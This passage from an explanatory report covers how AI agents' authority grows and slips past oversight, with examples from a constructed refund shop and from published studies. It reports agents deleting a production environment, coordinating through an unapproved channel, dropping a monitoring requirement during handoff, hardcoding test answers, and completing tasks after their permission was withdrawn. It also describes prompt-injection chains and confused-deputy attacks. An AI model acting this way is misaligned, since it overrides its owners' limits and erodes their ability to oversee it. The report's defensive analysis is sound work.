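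A company loses this protection if one agent fills both roles, even though its log still records an entry and an approval. Using two copies of one model is better, but they may make the same mistakes. Let p be the chance that the maker is wrong, s the share of the maker's errors that the checker would also make, and r the chance that the checker catches any other error. The share of cases in which an error gets through is then

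**p[s + (1 − s)(1 − r)]**

The next table applies this to the constructed shop's 4,000 recommendations, with p = 2% and r = 50%. The 50% value of s for a copy is invented.

| Who checks (constructed example) | s | Errors that get through, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| An independent checker | 0% | 40 |
| A copy of the agent's model | 50% | 60 |
| Two copies, checking separately | 50% | 50 |
| Any number of copies | 50% | At least 40 |

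So even an unlimited number of copies would do no better than one independent checker who misses half of all errors. A copy may still catch a slip that it wouldn't repeat, such as a misread digit. It offers less protection against fraud. A hidden instruction in a customer's email that fools the first copy may well fool a second that reads the same email, so the attacker doesn't need an accomplice.

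Some practitioners already try to avoid this. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that one AI should write the code and a separate one should write the tests, because otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should". At the educational technology firm, a different model checks the first one's output. Another interviewee looks for agents that "cheat" by writing the expected answers into the code to pass the tests. These interviewees are experienced, but the interviews don't include a measurement of s.

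Using different models doesn't guarantee that their answers are independent. Somarouthu's team sends ambiguous questions to models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. But Hill points out that separate systems may draw on the same data or inherit the same framing. Three models that read the same outdated delivery record could all give the same wrong answer.

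### The Kiro disruption at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks spending on AWS, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report and Amazon's reply.

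According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions as that person. The engineers could also make the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon attributes the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual work, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, but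 Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

In both accounts of the December disruption, an engineer had too much access, and the accounts differ mainly over what to blame. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro acted as an operator, because it chose what to do and did it with the engineer's permissions. The engineer would have answered any approval prompt, so a prompt would not have replaced the missing colleague who was supposed to check the engineer's work.

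Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the system by hand. But to tell whether agents make such errors more likely, we would need error rates for similar changes made with and without them. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates in its statement.

Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It also added staff training, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Peer review is a sensible remedy on either account because it puts a second person back into the process.

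After the retail outages in March, PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reported a further rule from an internal briefing note, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon had reportedly laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, so the remaining senior engineers might have had many changes to approve. Sign-off adds little if the senior engineer doesn't read the change. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

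### Permitted steps that change the process

An agent can also alter a process through many small actions. Tallam uses "workflow integrity loss" to describe cases where an agent's changes are each within its authority but together turn the process a person authorised into a different one. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up next week's calendar. Using only its permission to edit the calendar, the agent cancels meetings the user wanted to keep, moves others so that they clash, and invites people the user didn't want.

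The constructed refund agent could do something similar while trying to be careful. Suppose it starts asking everyone who reports a broken item for a photo, and closes the case if none arrives within two days. It has permission to write to customers and to close cases, but by combining these steps it creates a rule that no manager chose. The shop now pays for broken goods only if the customer sends a photo in time. Its refund bill falls, so a manager might even take the change for an improvement.

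Tallam proposes checking a plan's combined effect before the agent starts. For example, the agent would need the user's approval to cancel more than a set number of meetings. The software would also check important changes individually and pair each change with a way to undo it. This suits the calendar, where one request leads to one plan. It would work less well against the photo rule, whose effect builds up over thousands of separate cases, none of which has a suspicious plan. To spot that effect, a manager would have to watch totals, such as the share of cases the agent closes without a decision.

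Undoing a change has limits too. The agent can restore a cancelled meeting, but by then a guest may have made other plans. Nobody can quietly reverse a bank payment, so Tallam would require a person to approve it before the money moves. Tallam has measured the core of the decision software but has not tested the whole design with live agents.

### Taking a role back

Somarouthu gives an example of why organisations widen agents' roles anyway. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call only had to read them and type a one-sentence decision. A week earlier, the agent had traced 96.5% of the errors in another incident to two groups of servers. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done that analysis, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts. The agents also avoid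 duplicate reports, so when ten of them notice the same incident, they file only one.

The team expanded the agent's role in informing and recommending much more than its role in carrying out actions. Almost 97% of its tool calls only read data, and people must review any code fixes it drafts. This is AWS's account of its own product, and a fast diagnosis can still be wrong.

Keeping a person in the process doesn't always improve the result. Hill cites a review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people and AI working together did no better on average than the better of the two alone. The results varied by task, but if an agent is clearly more accurate than the staff, staff changes to its recommendations could make the outcome worse.

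The main objection to wider roles for agents is that people who stop doing a job may become unable to resume it, partly because they lose the skill. A banking engineer told Bosch and colleagues that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the ability to judge its output. An interviewee in financial analytics saw senior engineers become more productive while juniors became less effective, because the juniors didn't understand the systems well enough to check what the AI produced. If juniors no longer learn by doing the work, the company may later lack senior engineers who can supervise the AI. Both accounts are observations by people inside the organisations, and nobody tested employees' skills before and after.

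OpenAI's September post also reports that several teams that held sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as agents removing a bottleneck, which is probably right. But researchers may also have learned from each other at those sessions, and the drop in attendance doesn't show whether they have become worse at troubleshooting on their own.

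People can also lose the information they need to take over from an agent. The interviewee from the national platform worried about losing sight of how the whole system fits together, which makes faults harder to find. An agent can reduce this problem by keeping good records. The AWS agent logs every step and links each claim to the query behind it. An engineer who takes over may therefore have a better record than a tired colleague would have left, but still needs enough skill to use it.

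Finally, the organisation may no longer have enough staff to return to reviewing every case. If each review in the hypothetical shop takes ten minutes, examining all 4,000 escalated requests takes about 667 hours a month, or just over four full-time employees. Examining 1,200 takes 200 hours, or just over one. If the shop cuts its staff to fit the smaller number, it will need to hire and train about three people before it can examine every case again.

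Each month, the shop's remaining staff examine 200 randomly chosen smaller requests. To keep them in practice, the shop could hide the agent's recommendation on each request until they have made their own decision. It could then measure how often the staff and the agent disagree, and examine those cases to see whether the staff can still do the job.

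## Changed coordination between agents

Two agents together can do things that neither can do alone. Suppose the constructed shop also has a records agent, which looks up customers' addresses and orders for staff, and a mailing agent, which sends newsletters to outside email addresses. The records agent can't send email, and the mailing agent can't open the customer database. Then someone lets the records agent send messages to the mailing agent, so that customers hear about late parcels sooner. The pair can now email a customer's home address to a stranger, even though neither agent's tools, escalation thresholds or workflow role have changed.

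A single agent with both tools would pose the same risk, but an administrator could see both on one list. When the tools are split between two agents, they appear on separate lists, perhaps kept by different departments, and neither list shows the link.

### How agents become linked

Developers write some connections between agents into the harness. For example, a parent agent might start subagents for parts of a job, or hand off a task, with its instructions and access, to an agent that another team runs.

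Other links between agents form while the agents are running. In A2A, a Google protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its capabilities and prices, so that other agents can find it and give it work. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that when agents can discover each other this way, nobody can specify the system's boundary in advance. An administrator who approves an agent can't have considered every helper it will later find.

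Agents that share a memory, a folder or a message queue can influence each other without a direct connection. If the refund agent writes a mistaken note into a shared memory, the records agent may later read it as part of its own instructions. Agents can also open a shared channel themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through an unapproved channel and did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on.

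Finally, one agent may treat another's output as a check, for example by paying an invoice because a second agent has marked it as verified. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that A2A likewise accepts tasks marked as completed and does not verify them further.

If agent A gets a link to agent B, every agent that can influence A may now influence everything that B can influence. If six agents can influence A, counting A itself, and B can influence five, counting B itself, the new link connects up to 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of agents that had no connection before.

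### Whether a right can ever reach an agent

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a version of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix, with a row for every subject, such as a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In one example, Sam creates two files and lets Joe run the first and read the second.

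| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Subjects change the matrix through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. When Sam shared the file Data with Joe, the command checked that Sam owned the file and then added "read" to Joe's cell.

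The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could ever put a particular right into a cell that lacks it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every protection system. They designed commands that make the matrix simulate any given computer program, so that the right appears only if the program stops. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible.

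An administrator can still get an answer for many particular systems. If a system can't create new subjects or objects, it has a finite number of possible matrices, and a computer could in principle search them all. That search may be infeasible, since ten agents, ten files and a single right already allow 2<sup>100</sup> matrices. If agents can start subagents, the number of possible matrices has no limit, because each new subagent adds a row.

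Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one operation, but called such systems "not terribly realistic". Even their simplest example is not such a system, because its command for creating a file must also record the file's owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, one of them in a proof about how hard the question is for these systems.

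A more useful answer appeared in the same year. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* contrasts the general result with a specific system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, for which a computer can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the system. This is the take-grant model, which draws permissions as a graph. The nodes are subjects and objects, and an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Only four rules can change the graph:

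- Take: if X has the right "take" over Y, X may copy any right that Y has.
- Grant: if X has the right "grant" over Y, X may give Y any right that X has.
- Create: X may create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: X may give up rights that it has.

The hypothetical shop's two agents, database and email service form a graph with four nodes. At first, the graph has only the arrows in the first two rows below. Someone then adds the third arrow, perhaps by letting the records agent read the file that holds the mailing agent's credentials.

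| From | Right | To |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | read | Customer database |
| Mailing agent | send | Outside email service |
| Records agent | take (the new link) | Mailing agent |

No rule can move a right from one half of the graph to the other until the new link is added. The records agent can then use the take rule once to copy "send" from the mailing agent, and so can both read the database and email the contents to anyone.

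It might seem safer to point the link the other way, so that the mailing agent has "take" over the records agent. The mailing agent could then copy "read", which is just as bad. And the records agent could still get "send" if the two agents cooperate:

1. The records agent creates a new folder and holds "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The mailing agent copies "grant" over the folder from the records agent.
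3. The mailing agent uses "grant" to give the folder its right to send email.
4. The records agent takes that right from the folder.

If a chain of take and grant links joins two cooperating agents, each can obtain any right the other holds, whichever way the links point. A computer can check for such a chain in one pass through the graph, so the test is fast. Files and other passive nodes in the middle of a chain complicate the test, but it still takes linear time.

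In the model, removing the link between the agents may also come too late, because if the records agent has already copied "send", it keeps the copy.

The model rests on the cautious assumption that Miller found too strict, so it flags many harmless links. It also deals with copied rights, whereas linked AI agents more often pass each other information. In the late-parcel example, the records agent never gets the right to send email but only writes to an agent that has that right. Bishop and Snyder, from whom Miller took the distinction between permission and authority, extended the take-grant model to cover information. The shop could run a similar check by tracing every route data can take from the customer database to the outside.

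If there is such a route, the shop could narrow it instead of closing it. The records agent might be allowed to send only an order number and one of three fixed notices, and the mail software would look up the customer's address. The shop could still tell customers about late parcels, but the records agent would have almost no way to pass on someone else's address.

### The confused deputy

The mailing agent may send the address without being malicious, by using its own permission to do what an agent without that permission asks. This is the confused deputy problem again, with another agent in place of the stranger.

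The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to the company's billing file, because it kept records of use. When a user named the billing file for the debugging information, the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

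The compiler had permission from both the user and the company, but no way to indicate which permission it was using for each file. Tymshare tried tightening the rule for which files a program could open, but each new restriction broke legitimate programs, and the rule eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

A better solution is for whoever makes a request to supply the permission with it. The user would open the output file and pass it to the compiler already open, as the Unix shell does for `cat`. A user who couldn't open the billing file then couldn't make the compiler write to it. In the hypothetical shop, the records agent would send the mailing agent a credential for emailing one particular customer, and the mailing agent would use only that credential for the request.

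AI agents are harder to protect than the compiler was. The compiler could be misled only through the file name, but an agent takes requests in ordinary language, so it might treat any text it receives as a request. For high-stakes work, *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore recommends granting access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

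### Passing on less authority

Attenuation means that an agent may pass on no more authority than it has, and normally less. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that each agent should receive only the authority its part of the task requires, so that an attacker who takes over the last agent in a chain gains little. The limits should cover operations as well as tools. For example, an agent might be allowed to read certain rows of a database but not change them. Some agents might also need a separate permission to delegate at all, because an agent that is good at a task may be unable to judge which other agents are good at it.

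The paper suggests doing this with tokens based on Macaroons, a format that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014. The tokens rely on a keyed hash H, which turns a key and some text into a signature from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.

1. The payment service has a secret key K. It issues a token with the signature s₀ = H(K, token number).
2. The refund agent adds a restriction, such as "only order 4417". It calculates s₁ = H(s₀, restriction) and gives a subagent the token with s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
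3. The subagent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove the first one, because it would need s₀.
4. When the service receives the token, it recalculates the signatures from K and checks that the request meets every restriction.

The agents can narrow a token without contacting the service, which suits long chains. But a restriction doesn't limit how many agents use the token. If the refund agent gives ten subagents copies of a token for "up to $50", they can pay out $500 together even though each stays within the limit. To prevent this, the service has to keep a running total for the original token, or the refund agent has to divide its $50 among the subagents.

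Ibrahim and Li put the limit in the access rules instead. In their framework, an agent may use a resource only if three conditions hold at the moment of the request:

- a person has permission to use the resource;
- a chain of delegations that are still valid leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource, such as one department's projects.

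The agent can therefore act only where the person has permission, the chain has passed that permission on, and the current scope covers it. Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules never grant access unless all three conditions hold. The software checks the whole chain for every request, so cancelling the person's original delegation also cuts off every agent further along, unless another valid chain leads to it. This avoids the problem of copied rights in the take-grant model.

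In their example of the rule, a programmer called Alice delegates a task to a planning agent, which lets one agent read documents and another change code. A document contains a planted instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading agent can't do this, however it interprets the instruction, because nobody has delegated write access to it.

An attacker can still succeed if the reading agent repeats the instruction in its summary, the planner passes it on, and the coding agent carries it out. The coding agent has a valid chain of delegations back to Alice, so all three conditions hold. The intersection rule limits what each agent can do directly, but it doesn't prevent a confused deputy.

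The framework also leaves much of attenuation to whoever sets it up. In its basic rules, a delegation records who may act for whom, but not for which kind of action. If Alice can both read and edit a folder, an administrator has to add a condition to stop an agent that should only read it for her from editing it too. Ibrahim and Li name a formal treatment of attenuation as future work and leave each field to define when one scope is narrower than another. Defining this can be difficult because some scopes have no natural order. Permission to edit one budget, for example, is neither narrower nor broader than permission to read all of them.

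Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle. Ibrahim and Li tested their rules on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. In the largest test, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the rules for agents. Average times roughly doubled in the larger tests because some checks were much slower. These delays are still small compared with the seconds a language model often needs for one step.

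Existing protocols were a bigger obstacle to delegation between agents when *Intelligent AI Delegation* appeared in February 2026. MCP gave a caller full use of a tool and had no built-in way to pass on read-only access. A2A had no standard place for a chain of signatures showing who had delegated what. The paper proposes extensions to both but doesn't test them.

### Instructions that look like the user's

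A parent agent passes a subagent instructions as well as permissions, and the subagent usually can't tell which instructions came from a person.

When a harness starts a subagent, it puts the parent agent's instruction in the labelled part of the model's input that normally holds the user's message, because the subagent needs a task and has no user of its own. Anthropic explains that every task therefore looks fully authorised from inside the subagent. An automated reviewer that sees only the subagent's session has the same problem.

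Suppose a user asks a programming agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of the code on the user's own computer. The agent misunderstands and tells a subagent to delete 14 branches from the team's shared server. The subagent's session then begins with what looks like a user's explicit request to delete those branches. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted branches from a remote server after misinterpreting an instruction, though the company doesn't mention a subagent in that case.

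In auto mode, the classifier checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the parent's instruction with what the user wrote, and it can refuse the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because text that the subagent read may have taken control of it. This second check can only add a warning to the results. The warning may stop the parent from acting on bad information, but it can't undo what the subagent has already done.

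The check at the start has to determine whether the user consented, which is the kind of question the classifier handles worst. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly cover overwriting the code's shared history. A parent agent's instruction tends to be more specific than the user's original request, so a reviewer who sees only the instruction has even less reason to doubt it.

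Limits can also disappear when the parent agent rewrites the task in its own words. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which a requirement to keep a monitoring system in place stopped being treated as binding when one agent handed the work to another.

Even a small chance of losing a limit at each handoff adds up over a long chain. Suppose a user sets five limits, and each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving each one. The chance that all five survive is 0.95⁵, or 77%, after one handoff and 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, after three. This assumes that the losses are independent and that no agent restores a missing limit. A restriction in a token isn't lost this way, because the service checks it regardless of how the agents describe the task. But a user can't put every limit in a token. For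 example, "Don't offer a refund unless the customer asks for one" depends on the conversation, so agents have to pass it on as text.

Subagents could help by questioning odd instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that current models don't do this enough, because they tend to comply with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. The paper borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a slight misunderstanding can pass down the chain unchallenged. The paper recommends that agents stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. But too many such questions would bring back approval fatigue.

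A company can also keep its delegation chains short. Ibrahim and Li describe delegations with a maximum depth K, where K = 0 means the agent can't delegate and K = 1 allows one further step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either take responsibility for everything further along or stop and ask the person for new authority. An AI agent can't pay damages, so the first option makes sense only if a company accepts liability for it.

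Long chains of agents make it harder to trace who authorised an action. Michael Scott, security chief of the software company Immuta, describes the problem in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. In his account, an employee makes a legitimate request, the agent brings in a second agent or an outside tool, and the log shows only that a service account opened sensitive data. Scott gives no figures or named cases, but Microsoft described the same gap in logs.

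### A fraud check that relies on a summary

The example shop now adds a fraud-checking agent. It examines every refund the refund agent approves, independently reading the order, the carrier's record and the customer's earlier claims. Suppose 2% of requests are fraudulent, the refund agent would approve all of these, and the fraud agent catches 80% of them. Only about 0.4% of the refunds that pass both agents are then fraudulent. If a staff review costs $4 and catches every remaining fraud, it is worth the cost only for refunds above about $4/0.004 = $1,000. The shop therefore raises the refund limit to $1,000, and the two agents settle 9,800 requests a month, worth $770,000, without staff involvement.

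Some weeks later, a developer has the refund agent attach a short summary to each case so the fraud agent can work faster. The fraud agent can still open all the records, but it increasingly bases its answers on the summaries, and its catch rate falls to 20%.

| Constructed example, per month | Fraud agent reads the records | Fraud agent relies on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests up to $1,000 | 196 | 196 |
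| Caught by the fraud agent | 157 | 39 |
| Paid | 39 | 157 |
| Money lost | $3,080 | $12,320 |
| Refund size above which staff review is worth its cost | about $1,000 | about $250 |

The fraud agent is still as good at spotting fraud in what it reads. If it still catches 80% of the frauds that leave some trace in the summary, an overall catch rate of 20% means that only a quarter of all frauds leave one (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). The summary leaves out what the refund agent overlooked. A customer might report a third lost parcel in two months without the refund agent ever looking at the first two claims. Its summary then describes one lost parcel and a confirmed order, with no sign of fraud.

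On paper, the two agents have the same effective authority as before, because no person examined these 9,800 requests in either period. But the refund agent's mistakes now decide the outcome in 80% of fraudulent cases, up from 20%. The reason for the $1,000 limit no longer holds. Under the shop's own cost rule, staff should again review most refunds between $200 and $1,000, but nothing prompts anyone to revisit the limit.

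The shop's logs could reassure a manager, because they still show a completed fraud check for every refund. The manager might also take the fall in frauds caught, from 157 to 39 a month, as a sign that customers have become more honest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that each agent in a chain sign a statement that it has verified the next agent's work. These statements wouldn't help much here, because a signature proves which agent vouched for a refund but not whether that agent opened the records.

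The shop could find the problem by testing the fraud agent with 50 planted frauds. The agent would catch about 40 of them if it read the records, but only about 10 if it relied on the summaries. To fix this, the shop could withhold each summary until the agent has reached a decision from the original records. That would lose most of the time the summaries saved.

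## Growth in authority that nobody approved as a whole

In the constructed shop, the developer who attached summaries to the refund cases had no reason to ask for approval, because the change added no permission and made the fraud check faster. An agent's effective authority can grow through changes like this without anyone deciding how much it should have overall. Sometimes an old permission still applies in a situation the principal never considered. In other cases, people approve several changes separately and nobody works out how much authority the changes give the agent together.

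### Old permissions in new situations

Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change that can make an earlier permission out of date. The table gives an example of each for a programming agent.

| Class | Example | Why the old permission may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The owner switches to another company's model | A different model now chooses the actions |
| Capability | A new test tool reports its results to an online service | Running a test now sends data over the network |
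| Delegation | The agent gives part of the job to a new subagent | The user never assessed the subagent that now uses the access |
| Task phase | The agent moves from testing code to releasing it | Mistakes now reach customers and are harder to undo |
| Trust context | The agent saves text from a web page as a rule for later | A stranger's words now influence its actions |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the sandbox or the logs | The safeguards that made the permission acceptable are weaker |

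The classes overlap. For instance, saving a stranger's text as a rule also changes the agent's control state. Zhang and Zhang use the classes as a checklist of what to look at again, and a change on the list doesn't automatically cancel the permission. A change can also reduce the access an agent needs. If the agent starts checking code with a program on the user's computer instead of an online service, it may no longer need network access, but it keeps that access until someone removes it.

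Task phase is the easiest class to miss because the agent itself doesn't have to change. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and lets it run any command that begins with `git`, a tool that tracks versions of code. At first the agent compares versions and saves its work on the programmer's computer. Once the fix passes its tests, the same permission lets the agent run `git push`, which sends the code to a shared server. If the company releases new code automatically, customers may be using it a few minutes later.

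The model, the harness and the list of tools are identical before and after, so Zhou's fingerprint of the tools would still match. Only the loss from a mistake has changed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 2% of the agent's actions are wrong and a $4 review catches half of the errors. Reviewing a test run that could waste $5 of computing time prevents an average loss of 5 cents, while reviewing a release that could cost the company $50,000 prevents an average loss of $500. A programmer could sensibly decide not to review the tests, but the same permission also lets the agent make the release without review.

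The same thing happens when an agent goes from drafting a message to sending it, or from browsing a shop to buying. Robb's permission for Marketplace messages covered answering a question about the keyboard and, some messages later, giving out his address. Zhang and Zhang present their paper as a formal account of the problem. They have not measured how often permissions carry over in this way, but they suggest experiments that could.

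Shajari describes a change that doesn't fit neatly into any of the six classes. A company evaluates a trading agent under certain assumptions about market volatility, then lets it trade on its own. A severe disruption makes those assumptions false, although the agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials haven't changed. A company that watches only for changes to the agent would not notice that the assumptions no longer hold. Shajari's system would reduce the agent's authority, for example by lowering its trading limits or requiring human approval.

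*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to spot some of these shifts from logs. For each task a user delegates, software records the kinds of tools, actions and data the agent uses. If that set grows without a new approval to explain it, the software reports drift. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. Reading the sales spreadsheet fits the request, but the agent's first attempt to share a file would count as drift. The method doesn't require anyone to read the agent's prompts or the contents of files. But it compares actions the agent has already taken, so on its own it would report a release rather than prevent it. It would also miss the market disruption, because the agent would still be placing the same kinds of orders.

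### What public incident records contain

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported failures involving AI agents and the people who used or encountered them.

1. They took all 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as these stood on 17 June 2026.
2. They retrieved 979 records by looking up 98 agent products, using the collections' "agentic" tag, and searching titles for "agent" and "bot".
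3. They removed 29 duplicates, which left 950.
4. They read the news reports behind each record and excluded 255. Of these, 135 didn't concern a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm arose somewhere other than in the interaction with people.

The researchers then sorted the cases into 12 kinds of failure, and one case could belong to several. They found 44 cases of overextended authority, in which permission given for one purpose gradually extended to others. In one, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private. The December disruption at Amazon is another, although Kiro seems to have received the engineer's access all at once. The category therefore includes more than gradual growth.

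Another 56 cases involved behavioural drift, in which an agent moved away from its intended role over repeated use. In one, a Claude agent ran a small office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods until it had set prices to zero, bought a live fish and run the business out of money. It could presumably set prices from the start, so this change in behaviour didn't require any new authority.

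These counts don't show how common either problem is. Nobody knows how many agents were in use or how many tasks they carried out, so the count of 44 can't be converted into a rate. The collections contain cases that became public, so they would not include an agent that kept too much access for a year without causing harm. The search also missed cases. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records they had not retrieved and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in total, or roughly a quarter of the relevant cases.

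Overextended authority appears in 28 of the 242 high-autonomy cases (12%) and 16 of the 453 low-autonomy cases (4%), but Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences. Many of the low-autonomy cases concern chatbots, which often have little authority to overextend. The study is good evidence that these failures happen with products in real use and take recognisable forms.

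### What agents do when someone withdraws their authority

A permission can also go out of date because its owner withdraws it while the agent is still working. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do in that situation. Each agent's instructions allowed it to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions.

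Five models each worked through 18 tasks in 16 conditions, for 288 runs per model. In some runs the agent got no signal of the change. In others it received a notice or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task without authority when the service itself didn't check for it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
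|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

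The column for runs without a signal overstates how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it by rereading the records, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 runs without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

With the status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2, because it almost always checked the tool. Sonnet's fell only from 30 to 22. It stopped every time it received a notice of withdrawal, but it often didn't check whether authority had been withdrawn. Qwen did poorly with notices because, in 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions, it sent the change in the same step as its preparation, before a notice could arrive.

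A company that relies on agents to check their own authority may therefore lose that safeguard when it switches models, because this behavior varies greatly between them. Newer models may check more reliably, but the company would have to test that.

Ordinary performance measures can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro also used three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. Four of the five models made unauthorised changes in all three tasks and still received full marks under the benchmark's official scoring. The scoring compares the final database with the expected one, which stays the same when permission is withdrawn.

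### Checking authority at the moment of effect

A more dependable approach is to have the service check authority when the action takes effect. Shajari illustrates this with a trading order.

1. The agent proposes an order. The system approves it under the agent's current limits and marks it with the number 41, which identifies that version of the agent's authority.
2. The order waits in a queue.
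3. New evidence about the agent or the market leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. The version number becomes 42.
4. The program that submits orders reaches this one and compares the numbers. They don't match, so it rejects the order.
5. If the agent still wants to trade, it needs a complete new authorization under version 42.

Nobody edited a policy or cancelled a permission in this example, but a program that treated the queued order as already approved would have submitted it under a limit that no longer applied. However, the version number changes whenever the agent's authority changes, so a program that checks it also rejects small orders that the new limit would allow, and these must be approved again.

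Even a check just before the action leaves a short gap in which someone could withdraw the approval. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the service check authority and make the change in one indivisible step. This is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change, so the approval service issues a single-use reservation for that exact action. The reservation expires quickly because, until it does, the agent can still use it even if the owner has withdrawn approval.

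The check also has to confirm that the same approval is both in force and matches the current claim. Suppose a manager in the constructed shop approves a $120 refund for one coat. The customer then changes the claim to two coats, and the manager approves the new claim but withdraws that approval an hour later, leaving the first one in force. If a program tests separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current claim, both tests will pass. The program could then pay for two coats, although the only approval in force covers one.

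Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories about related faults in three agent products. The vendors have fixed all of these faults. In 12 cases, the product did something the user's approval did not cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw, a personal agent, could run a script a user had approved even after someone had rewritten it.

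Stopping an action in this way doesn't have to stop the work. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents had to fix bugs, test the fixes and publish them, but the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system after the agent had read that permission. Three models reached the publishing step in every run. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 of their releases. A service that also checked permission accepted none, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent instead published to a staging site, which the instructions had named as a fallback and the agent had permission to use. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

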